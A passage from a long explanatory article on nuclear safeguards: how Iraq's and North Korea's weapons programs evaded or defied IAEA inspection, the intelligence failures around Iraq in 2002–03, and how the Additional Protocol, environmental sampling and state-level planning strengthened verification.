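Even then Iraq concealed the crash program, the Rashdiya site and much of its progress on the weapon. These came out only after Hussein Kamel fled to Jordan in August 1995. Dillon and Baute recall that a meeting with him there added little on nuclear matters. But Iraq expected him to talk, so it invited the inspectors back, blamed him for withholding information, and led them to a cache of papers at his chicken farm. The documents Iraq handed over from then on, together with those from 1991, gave the inspectors almost all of PC-3's 1,574 technical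 reports.

### How close Iraq was

Published estimates of how long Iraq needed to build a weapon range from months to years, mainly because they assume different routes. A contemporary US intelligence estimate, quoted in the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, gave Iraq six months to a year to build a device if it had a supply of highly enriched uranium. That estimate describes the crash program if it had gone well. Garamone (2003), in *Iraq and Its Quest for Nuclear Weapons*, an article for the Pentagon's news service, wrote that Iraq was within months of an enriched-uranium weapon in January 1991, but left out the condition about uranium supply.

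Davis and Kay estimated that Iraq was 18 to 30 months away from having enough material for a bomb. That looks too short if Iraq had relied on its magnetic separators alone. It began installing them in January 1990 at about one a month, and at that pace it would have filled the 70-machine hall at Tarmiya in late 1995. The 25 machines running or in assembly would have made 5 to 11 kilograms a year at design performance, but one of the working machines was available only 15–25% of the time, against a design target of 55%. Davis and Kay thought highly of Iraq's engineers but said they did not know whether Iraq could have brought all 70 machines up to standard. Faster installation or enriched feed would have shortened the time needed.

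Iraq had not finished the weapon either. By its own account it had not achieved a practical implosion system, and its engineers were apparently struggling with capacitors and detonators. In later reports to the Security Council, excerpted in the Federation of American Scientists' compilation *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, the agency said it had found no sign that Iraq had built a bomb or obtained more than a few grams of weapons-usable material by its own efforts. Braut-Hegghammer described a grossly inefficient program that had nevertheless reached the threshold of a weapons capability. If everything had worked, Iraq could perhaps have made one crude bomb from diverted fuel in a year, but regular production would probably have taken several years.

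### Why nobody saw it

The inspectors missed the program chiefly because they visited only what Iraq had declared. Baute (2004), in *Timeline Iraq*, wrote that Iraq had carried out most of its secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, and that the powers inspectors gained later would have prevented this. He and Dillon called the failure inevitable and attributed it to a weakness in the system, not to mistakes by the agency's staff. That judgment is a little generous because, on Rockwood's reading of the safeguards agreement, the agency could have requested a special inspection, but it never did so in Iraq. Davis and Kay, however, found no record of any NPT party giving the agency information to justify one. The agency's directors in those years also had a policy of not working with intelligence services.

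Intelligence analysts and independent experts had written off calutrons as obsolete. They did not allow for microprocessors and modern controls, which made the machines far more productive than those of the 1940s. Export controls did not help, because any research laboratory could buy the components. Iraq had the iron for its magnets cast in Europe in rough shapes that would not attract attention, then did the final machining at home. Tarmiya had no visible air defenses or rows of fences, although the surrounding area was a military exclusion zone. Davis and Kay suspected that Washington's tilt toward Iraq during the Iran-Iraq War had also helped Iraq escape notice.

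The physicist André Gsponer maintains that the signs were visible. In *Iraq's calutrons* (Gsponer 2001), he wrote that he had worked out Iraq's interest in the method as early as 1979, but he did not write a report about it until 1995.

The failure to act on Iraq's centrifuge program is harder to excuse. Kelley reports that Western intelligence had followed Iraq's purchases for years and that European newspapers often discussed them. Inspectors arrived in 1991 with the serial numbers of machine tools that suppliers had delivered. Governments therefore knew that Iraq was trying to build centrifuges, but they did not bring a case to the IAEA or find the main site. Dillon and Baute complained that those who hold such information guard it jealously even when others could make better use of it.

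### The opposite mistake

By October 1997 the IAEA could tell the Security Council that it had a coherent picture of the old program and no indication that Iraq retained any practical ability to make weapons material. Inspections stopped in December 1998, when the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, and did not resume for nearly four years. Baute recalled that, without inspection results, people believed the most pessimistic speculation.

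In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged in a joint estimate that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons program and could assemble a device by the end of the decade, according to *Case Study*, a US commission's later chapter on Iraq. The main physical evidence was high-strength aluminum tubes, which most agencies believed were for centrifuge rotors. Iraq had tried to buy more than 100,000 of them, according to Albright (2003), and foreign authorities had seized a shipment in 2001. In September 2002, Vice President Dick Cheney had called the tubes "irrefutable evidence" (Barstow, Broad and Gerth, 2004, *How the White House Embraced Disputed Arms Intelligence*).

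Some American experts disagreed with the estimate, according to a comparison by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The State Department's intelligence bureau found the evidence inadequate to show an integrated effort to get nuclear weapons. The Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, agreed that Iraq was reviving its program but thought the tubes were probably for something else.

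Khidir Hamza, a physicist from the old weapons program who had left Iraq in 1994, told a Senate committee in July 2002 that Iraq could have enough uranium for three bombs by 2005. Inspectors in Iraq had been able to check the equally alarming claims of the engineer who fled in 1991, but nobody could check Hamza's.

Inspectors returned in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that they had found no indication of resumed nuclear work at any site they had visited. According to the British Iraq Inquiry, he also reported no indication that Iraq had sought uranium abroad since 1990 or tried to import the tubes for use in centrifuges, and said that documents supposedly showing a uranium deal with Niger were not authentic. The team also searched Iraqi trading companies for purchasing records, which Kelley writes contradicted the Western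 claims. ElBaradei asked for more time to finish. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later.

The Iraq Survey Group then spent more than a year looking for the program and concluded that Saddam Hussein had ended it in 1991. The group found that the tubes were best explained by Iraq's 81-millimeter artillery rockets. Iraq's earlier centrifuge had used a carbon-fiber rotor about 145 millimeters wide, and the former head of that project said he would have hesitated "a million times" before redesigning it to another size. But Iraq had asked for tubes of higher quality than its rockets seemed to need, which the group attributed largely to bureaucratic momentum.

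The same former head of the centrifuge project had, however, kept documents and components hidden at his home through years of inspections. Senior Iraqis told the group that they had expected Saddam Hussein to restart the program once sanctions ended. The inspectors had missed the hidden material, but their assessment of the program was correct.

The 1991 failure probably made the 2002 accusation easier to believe. Garamone's article on how close Iraq had once come to building a bomb appeared on 4 February 2003, six weeks before the invasion.

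## North Korea: from false declaration to arsenal

North Korea's safeguards agreement came into force on 10 April 1992, two months after the IAEA's Board affirmed that inspectors should check whether declarations were complete. By July inspectors had reason to think North Korea's declaration was incomplete. They never established how much it left out, and in 2006 North Korea tested a nuclear weapon.

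### The declaration

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 and should have concluded a safeguards agreement by mid-1987, but it set political conditions instead. The Soviet Union is commonly reported to have made membership a condition for supplying power reactors, which never arrived. Fischer (1997) repeats this report in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, an excerpt from a history published by the IAEA.

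In 1986 North Korea started up a reactor of its own at Yongbyon, about 100 kilometers north of Pyongyang, and around 1987 it began building a plant nearby to extract plutonium from the fuel. The reactor ran on natural uranium and used graphite to slow the neutrons, like the reactors that made the plutonium for Britain's first bombs. It could produce enough plutonium for about one weapon a year. American intelligence had noticed the construction by the mid-1980s, and newspapers reported on the extraction plant in 1989. Under a 1977 agreement, IAEA inspectors could visit only a small Soviet-supplied research reactor and a test assembly until 1992.

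North Korea's initial report of 4 May 1992 listed seven facilities, including this reactor, two much larger ones under construction, and a "Radiochemical Laboratory". Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, toured the laboratory that month and had no doubt it would count as a reprocessing plant once finished. The North Koreans told him they had used it only once, in 1990, to process a few damaged fuel rods. They showed inspectors the resulting plutonium, about 90 grams according to WISE, an anti-nuclear information service, or roughly 1% of a significant quantity.

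### What the samples showed

Inspectors took samples of the plutonium, the liquid waste, and the dust inside the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers handle freshly purified plutonium. Laboratories in Austria, other European countries, and the United States analyzed the samples. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) explained how the results contradicted the declaration.

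The dust gave the dates. Plutonium from a reactor contains some plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 in about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the count starts again from zero each time workers purify plutonium. If A is the number of americium-241 atoms in a sample and P the number of plutonium-241 atoms, the time in years since purification is approximately

age = 14.3 × log₂(1 + A / P)

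In mid-1992, plutonium purified one year earlier would have contained about 5 americium atoms for every 100 atoms of plutonium-241, compared with about 10 for plutonium purified two years earlier and about 16 for three years. The agency's results pointed to separate purification campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

Inspectors also compared the plutonium with the waste. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more of its plutonium-239 turns into plutonium-240, so the proportion of plutonium-240 helps identify the fuel it came from. If North Korea had processed only one batch, the finished plutonium and the traces left in the waste should have had the same proportion. The proportions differed, which implied that it had processed other fuel as well. The agency also calculated that the fuel had been irradiated more than North Korea claimed and must therefore have held more plutonium.

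In April 1993, Blix told the UN Security Council that the declared plutonium and the declared waste were like two gloves that did not match, so there had to be other plutonium that matched the waste and other waste that matched the plutonium (IAEA, 1993).

Isotopes can identify different batches of fuel but not their size, and Blix admitted that the analysis could not show whether grams or kilograms of plutonium were missing. If North Korea had secretly processed fuel from the Soviet research reactor, it had gained a few tens of grams at most. If it had used rods from its own reactor, it might have several kilograms. Albright estimated that it could have separated 6 to 13 kilograms, enough for one or perhaps two bombs, but warned that such estimates might be high because no analyst wanted to understate the danger.

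North Korea replied that waste from a small experiment in 1975 had mixed with the newer waste, and that the agency had misjudged how irradiation varied within the reactor. Some American and IAEA officials thought this might explain a few of the discrepancies, but it did not explain the dust in the glove boxes, and North Korea produced few operating records to support its account.

### Two buried sites

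The missing waste could have shown how much plutonium North Korea had separated. Blix estimated that reprocessing produces about 200 cubic meters of waste for each kilogram of plutonium. At that rate, the declared 90 grams would have left about 18 cubic meters, and a significant quantity (8 kilograms) about 1,600. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but the large volume of radioactive liquid left from separating them needs a special store.

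In September 1992 two IAEA officials visited a building about 150 meters from the Radiochemical Laboratory, under a standing invitation to see any site in the country. They saw a single storey containing some military equipment. The United States then gave the agency satellite photographs taken while the building was under construction. The photographs showed a lower storey, which North Korea had since hidden behind banked-up earth, and two trenches from the laboratory that could have held pipes.

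Other photographs showed a waste store of the kind that usually accompanied Soviet-supplied research reactors, with a distinctive pattern of round and square holes. Inspectors knew of a similar one at Tuwaitha in Iraq. In later photographs, earth and trees covered the North Korean site and the road to it was gone. Blix dated this work to the autumn of 1992, when inspectors were already visiting Yongbyon. A US official cited by Albright thought that North Korea had camouflaged both sites shortly before inspections began.

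Blix first asked for an informal visit, which he thought North Korea would find easier to accept. On 9 February 1993, after two months of refusals and evasions, he formally requested a special inspection of both sites. The agency had never requested one at an undeclared site. North Korea answered that the sites were military and complained that the agency was relying on information from a third party. IAEA officials replied that their own samples had raised the doubts, so they could not ignore the photographs. Having the samples helped the agency legally, since paragraph 73 does not mention intelligence as a ground for special inspections.

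Later that month agency experts showed the photographs to the Board of Governors in a closed session. On 25 February the Board decided without a vote that access was "essential and urgent", which obliged North Korea to grant it. The Board asked Blix to report back within a month. North Korea cited a joint American and South Korean military exercise and said it could not consider receiving inspectors in a "state of semi-war". On 12 March it gave notice that it would leave the NPT.

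The safeguards agreement was still in force when the Board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April and reported it to the Security Council, because withdrawal takes three months. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) gives the grounds: North Korea had denied access, and the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted. The Board therefore did not have to prove that the missing plutonium existed.

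In May the Council responded to the finding only by inviting North Korea to comply, with China and Pakistan abstaining. On 11 June, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, American negotiators persuaded North Korea to suspend it.

### The fuel in the reactor

The fuel still in the reactor was another record of its past operation. North Korea said almost all of it was the original load from 1986. But the reactor had stopped for 70 to 100 days in 1989, and the physicists de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt note suspicions that North Korea removed some or all of the fuel then. By 1994, original rods would have been in the reactor for eight years and replacements for about five. Inspectors wanted to measure a few hundred rods, but they needed to know each rod's position in the core because irradiation varies by position.

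In May 1994 North Korea started unloading the reactor before the agency's measures were in place. It let inspectors watch but not choose rods. It offered them samples later from the storage pond, but by then nobody could have told which part of the core a rod came from. North Korea had told the agency that the work would take two months, but by working around the clock with a new machine, reportedly unknown to Western intelligence, it had removed almost half the core by 27 May. On 2 June the agency announced that it could no longer select the rods it needed.

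Albright estimated that the fuel contained about 25 kilograms of plutonium, give or take 8. The United States sought sanctions but struggled to overcome Chinese and Japanese opposition, and North Korea warned that sanctions would mean war. The IAEA's Board suspended technical aid worth about $250,000 a year, and North Korea resigned from the agency. Former US President Jimmy Carter then flew to Pyongyang to see North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, and returned with an offer to freeze the program.

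### The Agreed Framework

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. North Korea agreed to freeze its working reactor, the two unfinished ones, the fuel fabrication plant and the Radiochemical Laboratory, and eventually to dismantle them. In return, an American-led consortium would build two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making plutonium for bombs, at a cost of about $4 billion. The target date was 2003. Until then North Korea would receive heavy fuel oil to replace the energy lost to the freeze. IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to monitor the freeze.

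The freeze lasted eight years, and the working reactor stood idle for nearly nine. The main effect of the freeze was probably to keep North Korea from completing its unfinished plants. By Fischer's figures, the larger reactor at Yongbyon was due for completion in 1995 and could have made 40 to 50 kilograms of plutonium a year. If North Korea had finished it on time and run it at full capacity until 2002, it would have made around 300 kilograms, more than ten times the amount in the spent fuel in the pond. That is an upper limit, since construction could easily have run late, but even a fraction of it would have exceeded the plutonium missing from the 1992 declaration.

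The agreement postponed the question of that missing plutonium. North Korea did not have to satisfy the inspectors about its declaration or open the two waste sites until a significant portion of the reactor project was complete, which in practice meant at least five to seven years. It did have to do both before key nuclear components arrived. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002), 17 rounds of technical talks produced no progress on the key issues. In 2000 the agency estimated that checking the declaration would take three to four years. The first components were due in mid-2005, so the work needed to begin by mid-2002, but North Korea would not discuss it.

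American critics complained that the United States was rewarding North Korea for stopping something it should never have started, and that other states would learn from the example. Supporters replied that the agreement did not depend on trust, because the oil and the reactors would stop if North Korea cheated. Fischer thought Washington had in effect decided to live with uncertainty about past plutonium to prevent more. He also noted that Washington would not accept further separation even under safeguards, where it would have been legal. In his account, the critics had no credible alternative, and most reluctantly accepted the deal.

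### Two explanations for the collapse

On 16 October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had acknowledged to the American envoy James Kelly earlier that month that they had a program to enrich uranium for weapons. North Korea later denied having admitted this. In November the consortium suspended oil deliveries, starting with the December shipment. On 12 December North Korea told the IAEA that it was lifting the freeze. Ten days later it began cutting the agency's seals and disabling its cameras, and on 27 December it ordered the inspectors out.

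The United States, Japan and South Korea concluded that North Korea's secret enrichment had already violated the Agreed Framework, the NPT, its safeguards agreement and a declaration in which the two Koreas had renounced enrichment plants. Later evidence supports the claim that an enrichment program existed. North Korea unveiled a centrifuge plant in 2010. *ISIS Analysis of IAEA Safeguards Report* (Albright and Brannan, 2011) also highlights the IAEA's findings on the origin of uranium hexafluoride cylinders in Libya, which, like North Korea, had ties to the Khan network that sold centrifuge technology.

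North Korea blamed the United States for cutting off the oil. The order of events partly supports its account, because inspectors were present at the frozen plants throughout and North Korea restarted the plants only after the deliveries stopped. The promised reactors were also far behind schedule. Workers poured the first concrete in August 2002, a year before the first reactor was originally due to be finished.

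The explanations are compatible, and how much weight each deserves depends partly on how advanced the enrichment work was in 2002. If North Korea was close to producing material, continued oil shipments would have kept its plutonium program frozen while it built bombs from uranium. If it was still collecting parts and experimenting, stopping the oil exposed the United States to a more immediate danger, because the storage pond held enough plutonium for several bombs. Nobody outside North Korea could find out which was true. The IAEA asked for information and offered to send a team but received no reply, and the Framework had postponed the thorough inspections that might have provided an answer.

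### Out of the treaty

North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT on 10 January 2003. It argued that it could leave almost at once because its 1993 notice had only one day left to run. The parties have never formally settled whether the withdrawal took effect. The IAEA's General Conference was still adopting resolutions on North Korea's NPT safeguards agreement in 2011.

North Korea's program advanced quickly without inspectors. It restarted the reactor in February 2003 and extracted plutonium from the fuel it had unloaded in 1994. The Nautilus Institute's *The North Korean Plutonium Stock, Mid-2005* (2005) estimated the total plutonium stock in mid-2005 at 40 to 55 kilograms, including 10 to 15 still in the reactor. The worst-case estimate of separated plutonium before 2003 had been 10 kilograms. North Korea carried out its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006.

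Multinational talks led to another shutdown in July 2007, and IAEA staff returned to monitor it. North Korea expelled them again in April 2009. In November 2010 it invited Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, to Yongbyon and showed him a modern hall of centrifuges inside the fuel fabrication plant, where inspectors had worked until the year before. His hosts said it held 2,000 machines with a capacity of 8,000 SWU a year, and they were making reactor fuel. Reconfigured for weapons, a plant of that size could produce about 40 kilograms of 90% enriched uranium a year. North Korea had apparently equipped the hall in about eighteen months, which suggests that its engineers had practised elsewhere.

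The plutonium dispute had done little to help outsiders find an enrichment site. Reprocessing had left waste and dust at a site that inspectors could visit, but they had no access to the enrichment work.

### What outsiders can see now

North Korea has tested six nuclear devices, most recently on 3 September 2017. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons and Missile Programs* (2026) cites a US intelligence assessment that the country could carry out a seventh test whenever it chose. The IAEA has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009 and relies on satellite images and published material, some of it from state media.

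In June 2026, North Korean leader Kim Jong Un visited a new enrichment plant at Yongbyon. The IAEA had already noticed a building there that resembled an enrichment site at Kangson, near Pyongyang. The agency compared photographs of the visit with satellite images taken during construction and identified the building as Yongbyon's second enrichment plant, with room for up to 28 centrifuge cascades, according to The Korea Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026). It also saw signs that a new annex at Kangson had begun operating in January.

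North Korea is also expanding the original plant. On 18 November 2026 the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, told the Board that builders had started another extension in mid-September and finished its exterior by late October. ABC News' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026) reports that South Korea's unification minister said in 2025 that the North had four enrichment sites, all operating daily.

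VERTIC, a London group that studies treaty verification, estimated in June that the plants at Yongbyon and Kangson could together perform about 90,900 SWU a year, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026). That is eleven times the figure Hecker was given in 2010. VERTIC calculated that this capacity would yield about 375 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, enough for 15 bombs at 25 kilograms each. The calculation predates the latest extension, and outsiders have to infer the machines' output from photographs.

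Estimates of the arsenal vary even more. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, estimates that North Korea had assembled about 60 warheads by January 2026 and had material for at least 90. In August, US President Donald Trump put the number at 57. The next day, South Korea's defense minister, Ahn Gyu-back, told parliament that private research organizations estimated 80 to 120, but that the exact number was impossible to establish (To Vima, 2026). In November 2025, a researcher at South Korea's state defense institute had estimated 127 to 150, according to Asia News Network's *North Korea may already possess 150 nuclear warheads* (2025).

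Some of this spread arises because some estimates count the weapons built and others count the weapons that the available material could make, which may be many more. The rest reflects uncertainty about how much uranium the plants have enriched and how much goes into each weapon. The IAEA cannot reduce this uncertainty by accounting for material, as it would under safeguards, because it has had no declaration to check and no access to the plants.

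In late November 2026, Kim inspected nuclear warheads. *What Kim Jong Un's latest nuclear tour signals about his stance* (Panda, 2026) calls this his most significant warhead inspection since 2023 and a possible signal of the kind of arms control talks he would accept. Kim has said he could return to negotiations if the United States drops its hostility and respects North Korea's status as a nuclear power.

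## The Additional Protocol

The IAEA began working on new safeguards rules in 1991, after inspectors learned that Iraq had enriched uranium next to buildings they visited. The work was still under way when North Korea refused to open its two buried sites, and the rules were meant to make such confrontations rarer. The work ended on 15 May 1997, when the Board of Governors approved the Model Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540), which a state can add to its safeguards agreement. The protocol contains the reforms that the Board could not adopt on its own because each state had to accept them for itself.

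### Using the powers the agency already had

The agency's staff put their first proposals to the Board in November 1991, seeking to use special inspections at undeclared places. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a history written for the US Department of Energy, traces the proposals through the Board's records. On 25 February 1992 the Board reaffirmed the staff's right to carry out such inspections, but added that they "should only occur on rare occasions". It is unclear whether the Board expected few violations or saw the power as a last resort. North Korea refused a special inspection a year later, which made such inspections look like accusations, and the agency did not request another at an undeclared site in the next two decades.

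The Board also changed the rule on reporting new plants. INFCIRC/153 requires a state to provide design information as early as possible before nuclear material enters a facility. Code 3.1 of the detailed arrangements attached to each agreement had set the deadline at about 180 days before the material arrived. A state could therefore spend years secretly building an enrichment plant without breaking any rule, provided it reported the plant six months before feeding in uranium.

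The 1992 version, called modified Code 3.1, requires preliminary design information as soon as the state decides to build the plant or authorizes its construction. For a plant that takes five years to build, this extends the warning from six months to at least five years. The change also made an unreported construction site a breach, even without proof that uranium has reached it. States accept the new text by exchanging letters with the agency, which is quick but can lead to disputes. Iran accepted it in 2003 and went back to the old text in 2007, but the agency said a state could not make that change on its own.

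The staff's plan to use intelligence was more controversial. They wanted to consider information that governments had collected "through national means", and Hans Blix, the Director General, wanted a small unit to assess it. Some governments strongly supported this, others opposed it, and the Board's decision did not mention it. Germany and Belgium complained about the omission, and the German delegate argued that Blix had a responsibility to use all available information, whatever its source, after assessing it critically. The German view prevailed in practice, as the Board looked at American satellite photographs of North Korea within a year. Critical assessment also proved essential later, when the Niger documents turned out to be inauthentic.

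### Programme 93+2

In 1993 the agency set up a team to develop and test stronger safeguards. It called the project Programme 93+2 because it hoped to finish in two years, in time for the 1995 conference on extending the NPT. The team worked out the technical, legal and financial consequences of proposals from the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, the panel that had earlier suggested the significant quantities.

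South Africa, meanwhile, had built nuclear weapons, dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991. It then gave inspectors wide access to nuclear and non-nuclear sites, and the agency found no sign that the country's inventory was incomplete. Rosenthal and colleagues took this as evidence that inspectors could reach reasonable assurance about a whole country. But South Africa wanted to convince the inspectors, so its case showed little about how well the same methods would work against a government with something to hide.

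In 1995 IAEA staff sorted their proposed safeguards measures by legal basis. Under existing agreements they could take dust samples at places they already visited, ask for more information about closed plants, and make more use of remote monitoring and published sources. They needed new authority to obtain information about places without nuclear material, to visit locations beyond the agreed strategic points, and to take samples elsewhere in a country.

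The Board's Committee 24 negotiated the new authority from July 1996 to April 1997. Countries with large nuclear industries but no nuclear weapons worried about cost and intrusion. Developing countries feared that safeguards would take money from technical aid, and the few states outside the NPT wanted to be exempt. The recognized nuclear powers mostly favored strict measures, which would hardly affect their own plants. Germany stalled until US President Bill Clinton telephoned Chancellor Helmut Kohl, according to the researcher Oliver Meier, whom Rosenthal and colleagues cite.

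The negotiators dropped several proposals. The United States wanted states to report dual-use equipment, which has both nuclear and other uses, but this proposal had disappeared before the staff presented a draft in June 1996. The agency had also proposed to verify imports and exports systematically, but the protocol requires states to report only exports.

NTI (2021), an American research group, describes each protocol as individually tailored. This is most true of the nuclear powers and states outside the NPT, which can choose among the measures. A state with a comprehensive agreement must accept all of them, according to the foreword to the *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)*, which the Zimbabwean legal group Veritas reproduces.

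### What a state must declare

A comprehensive agreement covers nuclear material and the facilities that handle it. The protocol adds the surrounding industry. Within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force, the state must send the agency:

- a description of every building on each nuclear site, including those that hold no nuclear material;
- its research on the nuclear fuel cycle, even if no nuclear material is involved;
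- the locations and capacities of its uranium mines and ore-processing plants;
- the places that make certain nuclear equipment, and the scale of their work;
- its plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years, once the government has approved them.

It updates most of this every year and reports exports of listed equipment every quarter.

The manufacturing list has fifteen entries. Seven concern enrichment, including centrifuge rotor tubes and the electromagnetic separators that Iraq built. Six concern reactors, fuel and reprocessing, and the other two are hot cells (shielded rooms for handling radioactive material) and flasks for transporting used fuel.

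The wider declarations make lying harder because they have to be consistent with one another. If a state declares a mine with a capacity of 100 tonnes a year, inspectors can ask where the uranium went. If another country reports exporting centrifuge parts to that state, inspectors can ask what happened to them. Private research is a weak point because the state only has to make "every reasonable effort" to inform the agency about some of it.

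### Access at short notice

The protocol calls the new visits "complementary access". Inspectors already at a nuclear site for other work can ask to see any building there, normally with two hours' notice. Elsewhere they must give at least 24 hours' notice, and the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* notes that this covers any location the agency specifies.

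The agency may visit declared nuclear sites and mines to check for undeclared activity. It may visit a factory or research center without nuclear material only to resolve a question or inconsistency, and it normally has to let the state explain first. At a location the state has not declared, inspectors begin by taking environmental samples, and they may look around more widely if the samples do not settle the question. If the state cannot provide access there, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency by other means, for example at adjacent locations.

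A state can also ask for "managed access" to protect safety, security, commercial secrets or information that would help others build weapons. Its staff might cover control panels, switch off computers, remove papers or let inspectors choose a few rooms at random to enter. These arrangements must still let the agency do what it needs to be confident that nothing undeclared is there. In a centrifuge hall, inspectors may be able to sample the floor and pipes without seeing the shape of the rotors.

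### Environmental sampling

Environmental sampling relies on the particles that nuclear work leaves behind. Enrichment plants leak tiny amounts of uranium hexafluoride, which reacts with moisture in the air and settles as dust. Each particle has the enrichment level of the gas it came from, so a hall that has made uranium enriched to 60% may still contain particles at that level long after its operators have gone back to making reactor fuel.

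An inspector takes a sealed kit to the site, puts on clean gloves, wipes a surface with a small square of cotton, and seals the cloth in plastic bags. Without these precautions, a speck from the inspector's previous visit could be mistaken for evidence from this one. The agency sends coded samples to its laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, and to other laboratories around the world. The network had 26 qualified laboratories by mid-2025, including some in China, Russia and the United States, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

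Technicians first check the cloth for radiation and for elements such as uranium. They can then dissolve the whole sample and measure its average composition. This is very sensitive, but a few highly enriched particles might go undetected among the natural uranium in ordinary dirt, so analysts also look for individual particles. One way to locate them is to irradiate them with neutrons, which split uranium-235 and leave visible tracks.

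A mass spectrometer then measures the isotopes. One type knocks atoms off the particle with a beam of ions, gives some of them an electric charge, and separates the charged atoms by mass in a magnetic field. Iraq's calutrons also used a magnetic field to separate isotopes, but they collected the atoms instead of counting them.

A particle of uranium oxide one micrometer across weighs about 6 trillionths of a gram and contains roughly 13 billion uranium atoms. If it is natural uranium, about 90 million of them are uranium-235. An instrument that detects one atom in a hundred would count about 900,000 uranium-235 atoms. The random error in a count is about its square root, so the error would be around 0.1%, which is easily precise enough to distinguish uranium enriched to 4% from uranium enriched to 60%.

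Other isotopes help reconstruct a particle's history. Uranium-236 hardly exists in nature, so its presence shows that some of the uranium has been in a reactor. Depleted particles alongside enriched ones suggest that someone has been enriching uranium, because every enrichment plant produces both.

Dating the particles is much harder. Uranium-234 decays into thorium-230, and the ratio of the two gives the time since the uranium was last purified. But uranium-234 has a half-life of about 245,000 years, so a one-micrometer particle of weapons-grade uranium, which contains perhaps 130 million atoms of it, produces only about 360 atoms of thorium-230 in a year. The agency's laboratories are still developing this technique.

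Sampling has other limits. Particles do not show how much material a state made, which was also a problem in North Korea. They may also have arrived on imported equipment, so a positive result can lead to a dispute over the equipment's origin. A negative result is weak evidence that a state has no undeclared activities if inspectors sampled the wrong building.

### The broader conclusion

For a state with only a comprehensive agreement, the agency can conclude each year that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful use. If a protocol is also in force, the agency can conclude that *all* the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful use, which is called the "broader conclusion". To draw it, the agency must have found no sign that the state diverted declared material and no sign of undeclared material or activities in the country.

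The conclusion therefore rests on a search that found nothing, so it is only as reliable as that search. The agency can take years to reach it. The United Arab Emirates' protocol came into force in December 2010, and Rasheed (2026), in *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?*, reported that the conclusion for 2025 was the fourth in a row, so the first was for 2022. Japan has received it every year since 2004, according to the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna's *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting* (2026).

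The agency has to renew the conclusion every year, so a state can lose it. Ukraine did not receive it for 2025 because the war prevented inspectors from verifying some previously declared material, although they found nothing that raised a proliferation concern.

States have a practical reason to want the broader conclusion, since it allows the agency to inspect them less. For example, inspectors can check a country's used fuel less often when they are more confident that it has no secret reprocessing plant. The adjusted combination of measures, called integrated safeguards, applied in 71 of the 75 states with the broader conclusion for 2024, according to JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency.

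### Planning inspections by state

The older system set inspection effort mainly by type of facility, so two countries with identical reactors received much the same inspections whatever else they had. Under the state-level approach, the agency plans inspections for each country as a whole. When its staff presented the idea to the Board in 2013, several governments objected that it could let officials treat states differently based on politics or foreign intelligence. The staff issued a longer explanation in 2014, saying the approach created no new rights or obligations.

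Planners begin with the routes the state could take to obtain material for a bomb. They estimate how long each step would take given the state's industry and skills, using a model secret plant with standard processing times. In an invented example, a country that mines uranium but has no enrichment plant might need one year to build a secret conversion plant, three more to build and run centrifuges, and a few months to make the metal. The agency would class this route as medium-term, which means two to five years. Near-term routes take two years or less, and long-term routes take five years or more.

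Planners set higher detection goals for routes to a weapon that are shorter or use more sensitive material. They then choose measures for each step, such as visits to mines, satellite images of possible plants, trade data on centrifuge parts, and samples from research centers. The IAEA argues that this treats states differently without discriminating against any of them, because every country goes through the same procedure.

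By June 2025 the agency had applied the latest version of this method to 45 states, all of which already had the broader conclusion. It was still adapting the method for the harder cases, which are states without that conclusion or without a protocol. In almost all of the 45 states, the expected number of field visits stayed the same or fell. The agency presents this as a gain in efficiency, but it also had to stay within its existing resources.

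### Who has accepted it

Australia signed the first protocol in September 1997. By 30 June 2025, 144 states had one in force, including 138 with comprehensive agreements, while 47 states with safeguards agreements did not. Guinea and Somalia brought theirs into force in 2026, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). The statement also cites the agency's report for 2025, in which the agency drew the broader conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others that had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol. The number of states with the broader conclusion was the same for 2024 and only one lower for 2023.

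The figures for 2024 show how conclusions depended on the agreements in force:

| Agreements in force | States | Agency's conclusion for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and protocol | 75 | All nuclear material stayed in peaceful use |
| Comprehensive agreement and protocol | 61 | Declared material stayed in peaceful use |
| Comprehensive agreement and protocol | 1 | None |
| Comprehensive agreement only | 31 | Declared material stayed in peaceful use |
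| Comprehensive agreement only | 14 | None |

The 15 states without a conclusion had an old version of the "small quantities protocol", an arrangement for countries with little or no nuclear material. The old version suspends their duty to provide an initial report and the agency's right to inspect them. The Board approved a stricter version in 2005, and the agency has stopped drawing conclusions for states that keep the old one.

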